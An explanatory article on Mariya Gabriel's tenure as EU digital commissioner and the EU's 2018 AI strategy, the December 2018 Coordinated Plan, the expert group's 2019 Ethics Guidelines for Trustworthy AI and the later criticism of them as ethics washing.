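# Mariya Gabriel and the EU's first AI strategy and ethics guidelines

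## Gabriel's appointment and the EU's 2018 AI strategy

Mariya Gabriel (born 1979) is a Bulgarian politician who served as the European Union's Commissioner for Digital Economy and Society from July 2017 to November 2019. During those years the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws and runs EU programmes, published the EU's first strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) and appointed the experts who wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The Commission decides collectively, and several people shared responsibility for AI, so Gabriel's own contribution to the two documents is not clear from her title. She was then the commissioner responsible for research until 2023, and since March 2026 she has been an Assistant Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

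### A commissioner under a vice-president

Gabriel was elected to the European Parliament in 2009 and served there until she joined the Commission. Her main subjects were migration, foreign affairs and women's rights, not digital policy. She steered the Parliament's work on a proposed directive about women on company boards. When Bulgaria nominated her, the Brussels news service Agence Europe described her in *EPP MEP Mariya Gabriel is Bulgaria's proposal for commissioner* as a deputy leader of the centre-right EPP group who had led the EU's observers at Gabon's presidential election.

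Gabriel got the digital job because of a reshuffle. Bulgaria's previous commissioner, Kristalina Georgieva, resigned at the end of 2016, and Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker moved Günther Oettinger from digital policy to Georgieva's budget post. Juncker then temporarily gave digital policy to Vice-President Andrus Ansip, a former prime minister of Estonia who already coordinated many of its main files, PubAffairs Bruxelles reported in *President Juncker temporarily assigns the Digital Economy and Society portfolio*. At her parliamentary hearing in June 2017, Gabriel told members that her term would be short and that she would concentrate on a few goals. The Sofia Globe, in *At European Parliament hearing, Bulgarian European Commissioner-designate Maria Gabriel lists priorities*, listed these as cybersecurity, the protection of personal data, copyright, and putting existing directives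 into practice. Agence Europe judged in *Mariya Gabriel given European Parliament's blessing* (2017) that she had taken no risks at the hearing and had kept to the Juncker Commission's existing line. The Parliament approved her on 4 July by 517 votes to 77, with 89 abstentions.

A commissioner has less freedom than a national minister. The commissioners adopt proposals as a group, and a proposal becomes law only if the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, agree to it. An individual commissioner can oversee departments, prepare proposals within the portfolio and argue for them in public. Juncker had added a layer of vice-presidents who coordinated the other commissioners. Blackman and Renda (2014), in *The New Juncker Commission*, identified digital policy as a field where this hierarchy mattered especially, since Juncker had split that field between Ansip and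 an ordinary commissioner.

Gabriel's instructions show that she ranked below Ansip, the vice-president for the Digital Single Market, the Commission's programme for removing national barriers to online trade and services. In *Mission Letter*, Juncker (2017) told her to liaise closely with the vice-president and wrote that, as a general rule, he would put no new initiative on the Commission's agenda unless a vice-president recommended it. Two departments would report to her, including DG CONNECT, which handles communications networks, content and technology, and whose director-general was Roberto Viola. Juncker did not mention AI, but his list of tasks included cloud computing, the Internet of Things, big data, false information online and the finances of the broadcaster Euronews.

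AI also fell within the portfolios of other commissioners, including Elżbieta Bieńkowska, who was in charge of industry, and Carlos Moedas, who was in charge of research. Two vice-presidents and five commissioners, including Gabriel, issued the joint declaration on digital policy at the Commission's Digital Day in April 2018, according to Agence Europe's *Digital Day concludes with appeal for innovation*.

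### From the summit of October 2017 to the Declaration of Cooperation

AI was on the Commission's agenda before Gabriel took office. On 10 May 2017, the day Juncker announced her nomination, the Commission adopted a mid-term review of the Digital Single Market in which it called for Europe to take a leading position in AI. In October the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, spoke of a "sense of urgency" about trends such as AI and invited the Commission to propose a European approach that kept a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the strategy that followed, cites both as its starting points.

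On 10 April 2018, two weeks before the strategy appeared, 24 of the 28 member states and Norway signed a Declaration of Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence. They agreed to work together on competitiveness, research and deployment, and on the social, economic, ethical and legal questions that AI raises. The declaration was voluntary and created no fund or legal duty. Romania, Greece and Cyprus joined in May and Croatia in July, according to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence* gives the correct number of initial signatories, although its headline suggests that all 28 member states signed that day. In the article, a Commission official attributes the absence of Cyprus, Greece and Romania to procedure rather than any real opposition.

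Gabriel told the press that day that the signatures confirmed that the Commission's three areas of work matched what states and citizens expected: technological capacity, ethical and legal questions, and the effect of AI on jobs and skills. Those areas were already settled. A draft of the strategy had leaked in March, and Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy* describes the same three. The draft scheduled an ethics charter for the start of 2019, and on 10 April Gabriel still thought recommendations on the ethical use of AI might come at about that time. But the Commission promised draft guidelines by the end of 2018 in the final text.

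### The strategy of 25 April 2018

The 2018 strategy is a Communication, a policy paper in which the Commission sets out its plans. Communications do not bind companies or member states. The strategy's practical effect comes from what the Commission can do alone, such as directing research money, commissioning studies and bringing people together, and from the expectations it creates about later proposals.

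The Commission defined AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by processing information about their surroundings and acting on it to pursue a set goal, at least partly without human direction. Its examples include spam filters, search engines, voice assistants, drones and self-driving cars. The definition is broad, and it is a little circular because it explains artificial intelligence in terms of intelligent behaviour. This does little harm in a paper about funding and future studies, but it would matter much more in a law, where the definition decides who must comply.

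The strategy has three aims. To increase investment and uptake, the Commission wanted stronger research centres, facilities where firms could test AI products, and easier access to data and computing power. It was particularly worried about smaller firms, because in 2017 only a tenth of the EU's small and medium-sized enterprises used big data analytics, compared with a quarter of large ones. A network of more than 400 Digital Innovation Hubs was meant to help. In the Commission's example, a small maker of metal car parts asks its regional hub how AI could improve production. Experts visit the factory, study the process, then propose and carry out a change, with the EU covering part of the cost.

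The Commission acknowledged that it could not say how many jobs AI would eliminate. It believed that automation had affected middle-skilled work first and that AI might affect low-skilled workers more. It planned retraining schemes for at-risk occupations, supported by the European Social Fund, and pointed to at least 350,000 unfilled posts for information technology specialists. Because member states are responsible for education and labour policy, much of this part of the strategy consists of encouragement.

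The remaining aim was "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". To meet this aim, the Commission promised the draft ethics guidelines, several studies of liability, and the European AI Alliance, an open forum where companies, consumer groups, trade unions and others could contribute.

### What the EUR 20 billion meant

The Commission based its case for more spending on estimates by the consultancy McKinsey of private investment in AI in 2016. These were EUR 2.4–3.2 billion for Europe, EUR 6.5–9.7 billion for Asia and EUR 12.1–18.6 billion for North America. The estimates are loose, but even the lowest figure for North America is almost four times the highest for Europe. Europe did better in research, with 32 of the world's top 100 AI research institutions by citations, compared with 30 in the United States and 15 in China. This suggested that Europe's weakness was in turning research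 into products and getting firms to use them.

The investment plan mixes yearly figures with totals for several years, which is where the trouble starts.

| Item in the 2018 strategy | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private research and development in AI, EU | EUR 4–5 billion | One year, 2017 |
| Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme | EUR 1.5 billion | Total, 2018–2020 |
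| Extra money from existing public-private partnerships | EUR 2.5 billion | Total, 2018–2020 |
| All investment, if states and firms made similar efforts | About EUR 7 billion | Each year to 2020 |
| Target to the end of 2020 | At least EUR 20 billion | Total, 2018–2020 |
| Target for the following decade | More than EUR 20 billion | Each year |

The target of "more than EUR 20 billion" was calculated from the rise in Horizon 2020 funding. That funding was set at EUR 1.5 billion over three years, or EUR 500 million a year, which the European Commission described as a rise of around 70%. (It had spent around EUR 1.1 billion from 2014 to 2017, or about EUR 275 million a year, so the rounded figures give a rise nearer 80%.) If national governments and companies raised their own spending in a similar way, the EUR 4–5 billion of 2017 would become roughly EUR 7 billion a year, or EUR 21 billion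 over three years.

On this reading, the goal for 2020 was fairly modest. Spending at the 2017 level would have totalled EUR 12–15 billion over the three years, so the plan needed another EUR 5–8 billion. The larger increase was to come after 2020, when annual spending would have to nearly triple, from EUR 7 billion to more than EUR 20 billion. A later Commission would have to achieve this under a budget that nobody had yet agreed.

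The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published in December, gives the strategy's first investment target as a total of at least EUR 20 billion for 2018–2020, followed by a gradual rise to EUR 20 billion per year during the next decade. Accounts of the strategy often report the first target as a yearly one, and the Commission's own wording makes the mistake easy. Right after the estimate for 2017, the strategy asks the EU to "increase this investment to at least EUR 20 billion", which sounds like a rise from EUR 4–5 billion a year to EUR 20 billion a year. The press release, the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence*, calls for an increase "by at least €20 billion", which would put the new money on top of existing spending. Neither reading matches a total based on EUR 7 billion a year for three years.

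The Commission extrapolated the plan's baseline from its own spending. About 13% of its research budget for information technology had gone to AI, and it assumed that governments and businesses devoted a similar share of theirs. The Commission also controlled very little of the EUR 20 billion target. Its own EUR 1.5 billion, which had to come from a budget already in force, was 7.5% of the total. Including the partnerships raises the share to a fifth. The other EUR 16 billion depended on governments and firms that had promised nothing on that scale, although France had just announced EUR 1.5 billion over five years.

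### Law: review first, decide later

The Commission took a cautious approach to regulation. It wrote that self-regulation could provide "a first set of benchmarks" for judging AI applications, while public authorities had to make sure that the rules for developing and using AI respected EU values and fundamental rights. The Commission said it would monitor developments and review existing laws "if necessary".

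The paper relies heavily on laws that the EU already had or was about to apply. The main one was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect a month later. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions, and a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. The Product Liability Directive covered physical harm, requiring producers to compensate consumers for damage from a defective product even if nobody was negligent. The Commission said AI made this difficult because a robot or connected device may act in ways that nobody envisaged when it first went into operation. The Commission promised guidance on interpreting the directive and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules, both by mid-2019.

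BEUC, the umbrella organisation for Europe's consumer groups, thought this was too little. Its statement on the day of publication, *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018), credited the Commission with seeing the risks of discrimination and of consumers lacking information and control over their data. But BEUC also wanted a clear commitment to update the rules on product safety and liability, along with other consumer law. It was in a minority. According to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*, business federations, the technology industry and the European trade union confederation received the Commission's paper fairly well.

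The Commission's order of work was defensible, since rewriting liability law before finding out where it fails would risk fixing the wrong thing, and the Commission had only just finished evaluating the directive. But the dates support BEUC's position. A report due in mid-2019 would arrive a few months before the Juncker Commission left office, too late for that Commission to pass a law based on it. Three weeks after the launch, Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, told the Parliament's industry committee that the department planned no legislation on AI before the mandate ended in autumn 2019, as Petitjean reported in *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Policy Brief* took much the same view of the strategy, summing it up as concrete research funding, clear social goals and "more thinking about everything else".

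### The Coordinated Plan of December 2018

The strategy needed the member states' cooperation because they controlled most of the money and all of the schools. Gabriel announced the start of this joint work at a stakeholder summit on 18 June 2018. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches coordinated action plan for artificial intelligence* (2018) quotes her as saying there that it was "time to pool our efforts and invest". Officials from the Commission, the member states, Norway and Switzerland met between June and November, and the Commission published the resulting plan on 7 December.

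The Coordinated Plan contains about 70 joint actions, by the Commission's later count, covering investment, data, talent and trust. The Commission wanted EUR 100 million in 2020 for young companies working on AI and blockchain, and up to EUR 1.5 billion for large test sites from a proposed programme called Digital Europe. It also repeated its proposal that the EU invest at least EUR 1 billion a year in AI from 2021. Every member state was to have a national AI strategy by the middle of 2019, either on its own or as part of a wider strategy. France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom already had dedicated strategies.

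The Commission "encouraged" countries to develop national AI strategies, and left the form, content and governance of each strategy to the country concerned. Annual reviews were the only means of keeping governments to the plan. The covering paper, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), also made the investment figures slightly more confusing. It describes EUR 7 billion a year as public spending alone, apparently as part of the later goal of EUR 20 billion a year, whereas in April the same figure had covered public and private spending together.

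Ansip and Gabriel both supplied statements for the launch. In the press release from the European Commission (2018), Gabriel compared AI to electricity and promised more investment, advanced skills and data while "safeguarding trust and respecting ethical values". Ansip gave the press conference, as PubAffairs Bruxelles noted in *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence*. The April press release had quoted Ansip but not Gabriel, although she had answered journalists' questions alongside Bieńkowska.

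### What Gabriel said about AI

Gabriel's most consistent phrase was "human in command". An interviewer at the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona, asked her in early 2018 about safety in a world of 8.4 billion connected objects. "Yes, there is a risk, there is a dark side," she replied in Euronews' *EU Commissioner Mariya Gabriel calls for a "humans in command" approach*, adding that digitalisation could succeed if it kept a human face. At the strategy's launch in April, Bieńkowska assured reporters that robots would never count as humans, and Gabriel said that the Commission's approach put "man at the commands", in the news service's translation from French.

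Catelijne Muller had argued for the idea before Gabriel did, at the European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other interest groups. Muller meant something fairly definite by it: a machine might make some decisions, but a person had to be able to explain the machine's reasons, and a person should decide where the risk was high. Her work also contributed to the Commission's strategy, according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. In her public remarks, Gabriel used the phrase only as a general principle. She did not say which decisions should be left to humans, or what should happen to a company that left humans out.

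She was more concrete about education. In Barcelona she argued that young people hardly needed training in media and cyber literacy and that the effort should go to parents, teachers and head teachers. Before her appointment, she wrote in *Răspunsuri la întrebările Parlamentului European adresate comisarului desemnat* (the Romanian version of her answers to the Parliament) that digital change would make some jobs disappear, create others and transform most. Ten months later, the Communication included nearly the same sentence, specifically about AI. This may reflect her influence, but it is equally possible that the same officials drafted both texts.

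Gabriel's fullest statement on the subject is her September 2018 article *AI Strategy for Europe*. It correctly stated the investment target, which the Commission's press release had blurred, as EUR 20 billion in total for the three years up to 2020 and an average of EUR 20 billion a year after that. She presented values as an asset in the competition with the United States and China, arguing that Europe had taken the lead on data protection and could do so again with "ethical and responsible AI". She had made the underlying argument about data a few months earlier in The Parliament Magazine's *The future of Europe and of the world is inevitably digital*, where she called the GDPR the "global gold standard" and said that services built on big data would last only if citizens and businesses trusted them. The argument is plausible, and the Commission's strategy also relies on it, but neither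 Gabriel nor the Commission offered figures showing that stricter rules had won European firms any customers.

She described the risks of AI in broad terms, naming lost jobs, missing skills, safety, liability and transparency. The strategy is more specific and covers biased decisions, discrimination and criminal use. None of these 2018 statements contains a call for a new AI law. She did not object to legislation as such, since in the same months she was defending binding rules on audiovisual media, on privacy in electronic communications and on how online platforms treat the businesses that sell through them. For disinformation, she preferred a code of practice that the platforms would write themselves. With a year of the mandate left, she told The Parliament Magazine that the Commission should concentrate on delivering the digital proposals it had already made "rather than thinking about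 new ideas".

In the September article, Gabriel wrote that she hoped Europe's AI guidelines would become "a worldwide reference". The Commission had appointed 52 outside experts in June to draft them.

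## The expert group and its 2019 ethics guidelines

The Commission opened its call for experts on 9 March 2018, almost seven weeks before it published the strategy. Nearly 500 people applied. On 14 June the Commission announced the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018).

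The selection criteria included a balance of gender, age and geographic origin. Smuha (2019) reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the members came from 28 countries and 44% were women. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the group from inside DG CONNECT, so her account is well informed but partly a defence of the work. The Commission wanted people who would have to apply the results as well as people who study ethics, so it chose company representatives, engineers, trade unionists and consumer advocates alongside philosophers and lawyers. One member, Catelijne Muller, had argued for the "human in command" principle before Gabriel took it up.

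### Two tasks and a rule of consensus

The group had to write ethics guidelines for organisations that develop or use AI and, due a few months later, policy and investment recommendations for the EU and its member states. The group's entry in the Commission's register, which EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reproduces, also lists helping to prepare legislative proposals as one of the group's purposes. However, an expert group cannot make binding rules itself, and the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines.

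The members first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018. Khalil Rouhana, the deputy head of DG CONNECT, opened the meeting and announced that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish businessman and former president of Nokia, would chair the group. Officials had already divided the members into two working groups, one for each document. At the meeting, one member asked for a legal framework to protect consumers alongside the ethical one, and wanted the mandate to reflect this. The officials agreed that putting the work into practice would "need to cover legal protections", according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

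Under its rules of procedure, the group had to seek consensus and could vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Smuha argues that consensus stopped any one interest from imposing its views on the others. It also gave every interest some influence over the wording. On the first page of the Guidelines, the group warned that members did not necessarily agree with every statement in them, so the 52 signatures show support only for the document as a whole.

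On the day it announced the group, the Commission launched the European AI Alliance, the open forum promised in the strategy. The forum had 1,000 members by the end of June 2018 and more than 2,700 by the following April. The expert group steered it and used it to collect comments on the group's drafts.

### Gabriel's documented part

When the Commission appointed the group, Gabriel said in a statement that it was "essential to involve all actors", from academia, business and civil society, and that she was confident AI would develop "for good and for all". At the first meeting, Carl-Christian Buhr, a member of her private office, told the experts that their work was important and that there was "no time to lose".

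Gabriel met Ala-Pietilä on 22 January 2019, a month after the group had published its draft, and thanked the experts. A Commission official mentioned the meeting in the European Commission blog post *Towards a Trustworthy AI "Made in Europe"*. Slides for the group's October 2018 meeting in Helsinki also list preparations for a lunch with an unnamed "Commissioner".

None of this shows that Gabriel proposed or changed anything in the text. Her connection with the group was mainly through DG CONNECT, which reported to her. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science at TU Wien and a member of the group, recalled in January 2019 that the department had run the selection. The department also provided the coordinator and organised the meetings. The group took sole responsibility for the contents, and stated in the draft that its views were not an official position of the Commission.

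### Nine months of drafting

The Commission gave the group six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it. Nine months is normal for a Commission expert group, but this one was unusually large. Smuha compares it with a group on digital change in the labour market, which had the same amount of time but only nine members. The timetable drew heavy criticism, including from some of the experts.

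The expert group met nine times in person between June 2018 and March 2019. At the Helsinki meeting, members planned three rounds of writing, with sub-groups delivering their first sections by 21 October, filling the gaps by mid-November and finishing by 3 December. Köszegi described the discussions as "intense, difficult and at times emotional". Vocabulary was part of the difficulty, since computer scientists and ethicists use words such as "bias" to mean different things.

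The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and invited comments for six weeks. It received 511 responses from companies, associations, research institutes and individuals. Member state representatives discussed the draft with the experts on 22 January. They welcomed it but asked for more explanation of its non-binding status and its relation to existing law.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) divided trustworthy AI into two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. Ethical purpose included both obeying the law and respecting values. Many commenters objected that this confused legal duties with moral ones, and some suspected ethics washing, the use of voluntary ethics work to delay or replace binding law. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text. In the final version, the group made "lawful" a separate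 component and said more plainly that complying with the law is not optional.

The change is smaller in practice than it looks. The group gave no guidance on how to be lawful, only on the other two components, as the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* points out. It assumed that organisations would meet their legal duties.

Commenters also asked what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a passage on trade-offs. Under the guidelines, an organisation should reason about such conflicts openly and record its choice. Some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form".

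The draft's slogan was trustworthy AI "made in Europe", a phrase from the Coordinated Plan. Critics found this too narrow because systems built elsewhere can cause the same harm to people in Europe. The group accepted that the framework should cover all AI used in Europe. The GDPR can similarly bind companies outside the EU that handle the data of people inside it.

The group also cut the draft's ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them. For example, it combined robustness with safety, and privacy with data governance. It added one new requirement, societal and environmental well-being, and dropped beneficence, the duty to do good, from the draft's five principles. Smuha lists this among the most disputed points, along with the long-term risks of AI, and reports that members often did not split into industry and civil society camps.

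### What the Guidelines contain

The final text appeared on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust throughout a system's life. Robustness is both technical and social, because a well-meant system can still do harm through poor engineering or the setting in which people use it.

The Guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete in three chapters. In the first, the experts derive four principles from fundamental rights:

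- **Respect for human autonomy:** people who deal with an AI system should keep control over their own decisions, and nobody should use the system to deceive or manipulate them.
- **Prevention of harm:** a system should neither cause harm nor make existing harm worse.
- **Fairness:** benefits and costs should fall on people without unfair bias, and people should be able to contest decisions about them.
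- **Explicability:** those affected should be able to learn what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a given result.

The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements. The descriptions below follow the summary in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

| Requirement | What it asks of those who build or use AI |
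|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Help people make informed choices, and keep the system under human supervision |
| Technical robustness and safety | Protect the system against attacks and errors, state its accuracy correctly, and have a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Give people control over their data, check the quality of data sets, and limit access to them |
| Transparency | Record how the system reaches decisions, explain them where possible, and tell people that they are dealing with AI |
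| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Look for bias in data and code, make the system accessible to people with disabilities, and consult those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Consider the effects on the environment, social life and democracy |
| Accountability | Allow audits, report and reduce negative effects, and provide redress |

The first requirement covers several degrees of supervision. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, which the Commission thought was often impossible or undesirable. A human "on the loop" can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human "in command" oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic and social effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. This definition gave Gabriel's 2018 slogan a practical meaning.

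All seven requirements apply to every AI system, but how strictly they apply depends on the harm it could cause. Recommending an unsuitable book does much less damage than misdiagnosing a cancer, so the Commission accepted that a program that recommends books could need less supervision.

The third chapter is the assessment list, a set of questions for organisations to ask themselves about each requirement. The group considered the list its main advance on earlier AI principles, which were mostly abstract.

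### An example: software that sorts job applications

Suppose a company sells a program that learns from an employer's past hiring, scores each new applicant and sends the top-scoring fifth to a recruiter. Fairness is the principle most obviously at stake. If the employer mostly hired men as engineers, the program may learn to give women lower scores even though nobody intended it.

The principle of fairness leads to the requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, under which the maker should deal with bias in the data before training the program. The maker then has to answer practical questions. Do the past applications resemble those the program will score? How will the maker test whether equally qualified men and women get similar scores? Will it repeat the test after the program is on sale? Did it consult any job-seekers?

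Under human autonomy and oversight, the maker should also ask whether a recruiter can see the rejected applications and overrule a score, and whether recruiters will have time to do so. Under explicability and transparency, it should ask whether applicants know that software scored them and whether the employer could explain a rejection. Under accountability, it should ask where an applicant can complain.

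The requirements to avoid bias and protect privacy may then conflict. To test for ethnic bias, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive information it has reason not to collect. The group recognised this tension in its draft. Under the final text, the company should weigh the two aims, write down its decision and be ready to defend it.

A careful developer would probably find problems this way that it might otherwise have missed. But the questions do not specify how large a gap between men's and women's scores is too large. The company also assesses itself, so a careless or dishonest one can give favourable answers. The experts were aware of this danger and wrote in the draft that trustworthy AI was "not about ticking boxes". Under accountability, they called for outside audits where fundamental rights are at stake, but the Guidelines gave nobody the power to demand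 one.

### Can AI be trustworthy?

Some critics of the draft objected to its central term, "trustworthy". They argued that trust belongs to relations between people, so it makes no sense to apply it to a machine. People rely on a lift and may be hurt when it fails, but a lift cannot break a promise as a colleague can. On this view, the term wrongly implies that software can act in good faith, and it may draw attention away from the people who should be held responsible for the software.

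The group kept the term and added a paragraph to explain it. The experts replied that trustworthiness is a property of "the system in its overall context", which includes everyone who builds, sells, operates or uses the system, and the procedures they follow. The draft already contained part of this idea, since it mentioned trust in laws and in the governance of companies as well as in technology.

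This is a reasonable answer to the objection about meaning. A rejected applicant can sensibly ask whether the employer and the software company deserve trust, even if it is meaningless to ask that about the program. But the wider definition is harder to apply. The same program could be part of a trustworthy system at one employer and an untrustworthy one at another, depending on how recruiters use its scores, so testing the software alone could not show whether the system is trustworthy.

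The Commission did not always use "trustworthy" in the wider sense. In its own paper, it hoped to establish a "brand" of trustworthy AI known for ethical and secure products, which treats trustworthiness as a quality of the product. It also expected ethical AI to gain public acceptance more easily, but a company can win trust without deserving it.

### The Commission's response of 8 April 2019

On the day the Guidelines appeared, the Commission adopted a Communication about them, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*. According to Smuha, the Commission has about 700 active expert groups and rarely devotes a Communication to a report by one of them. A Communication commits all the commissioners, not only Gabriel.

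The Commission endorsed the Guidelines cautiously. It "supports" the seven requirements, "encourages" organisations to apply them, and "welcomes" the group's work as useful input for policy. It did not adopt the Guidelines as its own rules, and it noted that they created no new legal obligations. In the December draft, the experts had promised a mechanism for organisations to sign up formally, but the Commission asked organisations in its Communication only to apply the requirements and try out the assessment list.

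Gabriel and Ansip both commented that day. Ansip called ethical AI "a win-win proposition", a phrase that also appears in the Communication. EUbusiness' *EU sets out guidelines for ethical articial intelligence* (2019) reported that Gabriel described the result as "a solid foundation based on EU values" and stressed the part businesses, academia and civil society had played. She promised to put the requirements into practice and to encourage an international discussion, but did not single out any requirement or mention legislation.

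The Commission planned to compare its approach with the draft guidelines of Japan, Canada and Singapore, and then to seek wider agreement through forums such as the G7 and G20. It also wanted companies from outside the EU to join the pilot and intended to contribute to international technical standards.

Countries quickly agreed on general principles. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published AI principles that 42 countries adopted. They use the term "trustworthy AI" and largely match the Guidelines. In June the G20, which includes China and Russia, expressed support for principles drawn from the OECD's. This spread supports the framework less strongly than Smuha believes. She takes it as confirmation that the framework is sound, but she also reports that the Commission and several of the EU's experts sat on the OECD's expert group. The OECD text is also more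 abstract and has no assessment list, so countries could accept it without deciding what a company would have to do. Gabriel's hope for "a worldwide reference" was fulfilled more in the vocabulary countries adopted than in the detailed method.

### The pilot and the revised list

The group had wanted to test the assessment list on a few real uses of AI before publishing it, but there was no time. The experts instead proposed a pilot after publication, and the Commission agreed. It ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019), published at the launch, explained that participants could fill in an online survey or share good practice through the AI Alliance, and that the group would also interview selected organisations in depth. The experts presented their policy recommendations on the day the pilot began.

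By the European Commission's count, more than 350 stakeholders took part in the voluntary exercise, fewer than had commented on the draft. The figure covers participants, not AI systems tested. The responses showed where the questions needed adapting to particular settings. The Communication had provided for an update of the Guidelines at the start of 2020. The group instead revised the assessment list and published it in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI).

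ALTAI begins with a new step, an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. Organisations answer, for example, whether the system respects freedom of expression and assembly, and whether they have a process for finding and correcting violations. Questions on the seven requirements come next, as Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes. The maker of the hiring program would therefore have to consider applicants' rights before accuracy or data quality. The Commission offers ALTAI as a document and a web tool.

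Organisations complete ALTAI for themselves and do not have to report it, so its use is hard to measure. The seven requirements are easier to trace. The AI Act's preamble refers to them, and the Luxembourg research institute LIST presents them under the heading "seven principles" on *Test your model*, its site for testing AI models. This is evidence that people still refer to the requirements, but it does not show how many developers work through ALTAI's questions.

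## The charge of ethics washing and the later AI Act

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, signed the Guidelines and then attacked them in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in the week they appeared. He accused industry of using ethical debate to delay binding law, and said industry representatives had forced the strongest part out of the text. He also thought the Guidelines were better than anything the United States or China had produced.

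### The missing red lines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining red lines for the group and ran several workshops. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, lists four of the uses Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, the automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI that operates in disguise.

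After several meetings, the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told Metzinger to take out every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). Metzinger said that industry members had threatened to leave the group if the word stayed. Ursula Pachl, who represented the consumer organisation BEUC, blamed the loss of the term "red lines" in particular on Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

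These accounts come from people who lost the argument. But the term did disappear, and none of these reports includes a different explanation from the other side. The four uses stayed in the Guidelines under the milder heading of "critical concerns", which developers should consider carefully.

Metzinger complained that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. This is slightly too strong, since the final text treats human dignity as absolute and tells organisations not to proceed where no acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledged the point about trade-offs in his slides of 19 March 2019, which the European Parliament has posted online. But the group no longer ruled out any of the four named uses. This matters because a company that sells face recognition can persuade itself that its product respects human dignity, but would have found it much harder to dispute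 a statement that nobody should build such a product.

### What Metzinger meant by ethics washing

Metzinger argued that companies used ethics washing to gain time, because prolonging the debate let them keep their business models for longer. He told Klöver and Fanta that politicians sometimes did the same.

Metzinger went further in the newspaper article, describing the ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy" in the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Gabriel had been promoting that strategy for a year. She had presented ethical AI's potential to help Europe compete as an advantage of the policy, but Metzinger distrusted the policy because of this commercial aim.

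Yet he called the Guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and, in the same sentence, the best text in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, also quotes him as saying that the grounding in European fundamental rights was excellent and the abstract principles were at least acceptable. He objected to what had happened to the concrete applications and the long-term risks.

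Metzinger wanted universities to take over the debate. He told university leaders in Paris that the EU should spend an eighth of its AI research money on the ethics of the technology, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). He represented the European University Association in the expert group, and its members would presumably have received much of that money. He was therefore speaking for an interested party, though his account of the drafting may still be right.

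Pachl's simpler complaint was that voluntary guidelines were "far too little". She wanted the group to discuss product safety, data protection and liability. The Guidelines could raise questions such as which firm has to pay when several contribute to a system that causes harm, or how a consumer can challenge an automated decision, but only a law could give consumers answers they could rely on.

### The group's members and their funding

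Klöver and Fanta count 23 company representatives among the 52 experts, or 26 including lobbying associations. EUobserver also counts 26 business members, but out of 56, alongside 21 academics, six people from civil society and three from public agencies. The larger total may include replacements, since the European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only when another union gave one up. On these figures, business held between 44% and 50% of the seats. This was short of a majority, but the group decided by consensus, so business members could still block a proposal.

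Pachl pointed out that the software company SAP was represented in the group in three ways, through an employee, its trade association DigitalEurope, and Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection and, by Klöver and Fanta's count, only four ethicists. EUobserver reported, based on internal documents, that the Commission had at first planned to include fewer companies and more civil society experts.

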